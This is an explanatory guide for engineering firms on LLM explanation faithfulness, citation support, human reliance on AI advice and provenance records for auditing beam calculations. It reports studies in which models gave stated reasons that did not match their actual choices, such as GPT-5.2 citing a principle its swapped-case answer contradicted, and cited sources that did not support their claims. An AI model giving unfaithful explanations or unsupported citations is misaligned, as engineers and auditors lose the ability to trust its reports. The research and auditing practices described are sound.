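Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like this depend on failures that disappear as models improve. They measured instead whether an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answer to a similar question. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

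gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers (here, other LLMs) predict 80% of a model's answers correctly without its explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has reduced their errors by 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, the reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models, including stronger models.

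Written reasons therefore contain real information about how a model behaves, but they can also mislead. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

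The same idea works as a quick test on the beam. Suppose an LLM rejects the IPE 300 "because it deflects more than 15 mm". If the load is reduced to 15 kN per metre and nothing else in the request changes, the IPE 300 deflects 14.4 mm and the LLM should accept it. If it still chooses the IPE 330, the reason it gave was incomplete or false.

Larger models may do better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but not among proprietary ones, so the biggest hosted model may not give the most faithful reasons.

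Some reasons are easy to check against the input. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates described in short profiles, then say which one they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. When a fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, this changed the choice more than an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two gave no clear result.

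These models were much smaller than the ones most engineers use, so the 32% may not apply to larger models. Engineers can still use the method, though. If an LLM rejects a steel section on the grounds that the catalogue gives no second moment of area, the engineer can check the catalogue.

Faithfulness matters less when the written working contains a formula and its numbers, because anyone can redo the calculation, whatever process produced it. If the working is right, the engineer can use the result. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to use the stated reasons to predict how the tool will treat the next beam.

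### Whether citations support the claims

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is off topic, or is on topic but doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked for all three problems in reports that 14 LLMs wrote after searching the web. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

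When the models were allowed to search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the reports would have looked just as well sourced.

The strict scoring may have made the models look somewhat worse than they were. An LLM judge compared each claim with its source and, if uncertain, counted the claim as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have belonged to only some of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes two other benchmarks, one where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% and one where the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. Newer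 models may have improved on all these figures, but engineers should still open the source before accepting a design limit.

Opening a cited source takes less time if the tool shows the exact passage. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic's citation feature points to the exact characters in a document that a statement draws on. The engineer still has to check whether the passage applies. A design guide may recommend a deflection limit of span/250 for floors, as the tool claims, while the client's brief sets a stricter one. The guide may also have a newer edition with a different figure.

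Nor do citations necessarily improve the design: in the repair study, removing the quoted code clauses left compliance unchanged.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An explanation that is merely persuasive will make people more likely to accept advice whether it is correct or wrong.

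Three sets of experiments allow this comparison. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked people with an engineering background, mostly students, to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets. Some also saw a similar bracket that the AI would have recommended. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's score, to Siemens factory workers looking for faulty electronic products and to American radiologists looking for lung lesions. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people, none of them professional buyers, judge the prices of used cars with or without written explanations.

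| Experiment | Accepted right advice, without → with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nandy and colleagues, brackets (medians) | 76% → 73% | 67% → 83% |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

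The bracket experiment is closest to engineering design, and it found no measurable effect. Each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so the rise from 67% to 83% is the difference between rejecting four and rejecting five. One participant said that an image couldn't explain the intricacies of an optimization algorithm. The extra bracket also did little to help people choose the better of the two they were comparing.

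The factory workers benefited most. Their average accuracy was 88.6% without heatmaps and 96.3% with them, compared with 95.6% for the AI alone. They took no longer over each image with heatmaps. Only about 48 people took part, but the task copied their normal job, and the study tested a whole shift.

The radiologists' overall accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%, although they rejected fewer of the wrong calls. The two groups may have differed because the workers could check the heatmap more easily. Each worker could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product, which makes a missing component easy to see. A radiologist who looks at a marked patch of lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

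The car-price experiment shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone to spot errors. The AI was right 75% of the time. Accepting 4.7 points more of its right advice and rejecting 2.3 points less of its wrong advice changes overall accuracy by:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ +2.9 percentage points

If the AI had been right only 25% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about half a point. The drop in rejections was small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

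Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined verdict. Yet both assessments came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. A display reading "three out of three runs agree" could easily make an engineer less likely to reject a wrong output too.

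People often like explanations that don't improve their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed and looked at the explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) found that 34 people with programming experience gave a code-review tool an average trust score of 3.41 out of 5 without explanations and 3.99 with detailed ones. The experiment did not measure whether the explanations helped them catch more of the tool's mistakes, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

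### When explanations help

Researchers noticed the problem well before the current models. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) described many papers in which explanations had failed to stop people from accepting wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that some of those explanations had not made the AI's answer easy enough to check. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is most useful when it lets someone confirm or reject the answer.

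This fits the later results reasonably well, including the contrast between the factory workers and the radiologists. It also helps in choosing between explanations of the same beam. "The IPE 330 provides adequate stiffness for this span" leaves the engineer to do the whole calculation. The following line takes about a minute to check:

5 × 20 × 6,000⁴ / (384 × 210,000 × 117,700,000) = 13.7 mm, limit 15 mm (client's brief, clause 4.2)

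The engineer still has to know that the formula assumes ends that rotate freely. An explanation can speed up a check, but it can't make up for knowledge the engineer lacks.

Correcting the tool's output also has to be easy. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If approving a beam takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, some engineers will approve beams they have doubts about.

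It also helps if the reader cares about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that people accepted AI advice too readily mainly in studies that used paid online workers or tasks unlike the participants' own jobs. The evidence of this was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work. This is encouraging for engineering firms, though a reviewer tired from checking many beams may also accept AI advice too readily.

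Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. Mishra and colleagues note that such designs reduce overreliance but take more effort. A beam tool could hide its answer of 13.7 mm until the engineer has entered the load from the drawing and a rough estimate of the deflection.

A firm can plant errors to test whether its AI tool's explanations help reviewers, just as it would to measure their catch rate. It should show some of the wrong calculations with the explanation and some without, and include correct ones to see whether reviewers start rejecting those too. Twenty wrong calculations with the explanation and twenty without are too few. If reviewers caught 16 with it and 12 without, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 30% of the time even if the explanation had no effect.

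### A provenance display for the beam

Provenance is the record of which sources, inputs, software versions and steps led to an output. A good display makes each of these quick to check, including the source tracing that requirements engineers asked Shah and colleagues for. The entries here are invented:

| Field | Entry for the 6 m beam |
|---|---|
| Requirement and clause | Deflection no more than 15 mm: client's brief, clause 4.2, with the sentence shown |
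| Source edition | Brief, issue C, 12 October 2026. Newer issue on file: none |
| Inputs and who confirmed them | Load 20 kN per metre: load schedule, issue B, confirmed by A. Lind. Ends free to rotate: drawing S-14, confirmed by A. Lind. Steel, E = 210 GPa: filled in by the LLM, **not confirmed** |
| Model and solver versions | LLM: gpt-oss-120b, saved copy of 4 November, seed 42. Solver: OpenSeesPy 3.7.1 |
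| Executed files | beam_07_run1.py (IPE 300) and beam_07_run2.py (IPE 330), each with a fingerprint |
| Checks passed | IPE 330: 13.7 mm against 15 mm. Support forces: 120 kN, as expected from the drawings |
| Checks failed | IPE 300: 19.2 mm against 15 mm |
| Checks not run | Sideways buckling, connections |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor: approval withheld until the open items are closed |

The most useful entries are probably the ones in bold and under "not run". A display with only green ticks doesn't show the reviewer where to look, and the reviewer can easily mistake a check that nobody ran for one that passed. The failed run is worth keeping because it shows why the tool moved to a heavier section.

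The engineer confirms each input separately, because a single button for the whole model would confirm the steel along with everything else. The display should show the source passage or part of the drawing beside each value, so the engineer can compare the two without searching a 50-page brief.

Some indirect support exists for putting sources ahead of explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may prefer to look at the evidence. The experiments on explanations did not test a provenance display of this kind, so a firm should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

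### Entities, activities and agents

If several programs contribute to the record, they need a common way to write it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic terms:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as the load schedule, the solver's input file or the calculated deflection.
- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as drafting the file or running the solver.
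- An **agent** is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A. Lind is an agent in this sense, and so is the firm.

The last term is broader than the usual meaning of "AI agent", and listing the LLM under it does not relieve the signing engineer of responsibility.

PROV links the three with relations. The solver run *used* beam_07_run2.py and *generated* the deflection of 13.7 mm. The drafting step had generated that file, using the load schedule and the drawing. An auditor can follow these links back from the deflection to the source documents.

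The links also work forwards. If the client issues a new load schedule that raises the load to 25 kN per metre, a program can list every result that depended on the old schedule. The 6 m beam would be on the list, and its recalculated deflection of 17.1 mm would exceed the limit. Without the links, someone would have to remember which of several hundred calculations had used issue B.

### Replaying a file and asking again

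An auditor can check the 13.7 mm by running the stored file in the same version of the solver. The result should match exactly, though a large crash model also needs the same core count and repeatability settings. If the number differs, the file, the software or the machine has changed, and the record should help show which.

Asking the LLM again may produce a different file, but that would not show that the original record was false. Repeating the request helps a firm test the tool but not account for a particular beam.

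An auditor can also replay an agent's whole run without calling the LLM, by feeding the stored replies back into the surrounding software. This tests whether the software handled the replies correctly, for example whether it passed 20 kN per metre to the solver and not 20 kN in total. A surrogate's prediction is simpler to replay, provided the firm has kept the trained model as well as its name.

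### What to keep for an audit

For each result that someone may have to justify later, the firm should keep:

- the complete text sent to the LLM, including the provider-independent instructions the firm added and any documents the software retrieved
- the LLM's replies as they arrived, and any changes that people made afterwards
- the names and versions of the LLM, solver and checking programs, with their settings
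- the files that the solver actually ran, and its full output
- copies of the source documents in the editions used, because links stop working and publishers replace pages
- the result of every check, including failures and checks that someone chose to skip
- who confirmed each input, who reviewed the result, and when

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so an auditor can tell whether the stored file is the one the solver ran. The firm has to keep the fingerprints where people who can edit the files cannot reach them, or someone could replace both the file and its fingerprint. The stored requests may contain a client's confidential information, so the firm also needs to control who can read them.

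A result can be wrong even when its record is complete. If A. Lind had confirmed a total load of 20 kN without looking, the fingerprints would still match and the deflection check would still pass. But the record would let a later reviewer find the mistake quickly by comparing the load in the file with the load schedule.

Provenance also cannot show that the load schedule was right or that it included every load on the beam. It cannot show that a person who clicked "confirm" had read the drawing either, although the confirmation times may give a hint. For example, fifty confirmations in two minutes would be a good reason to check those beams again.
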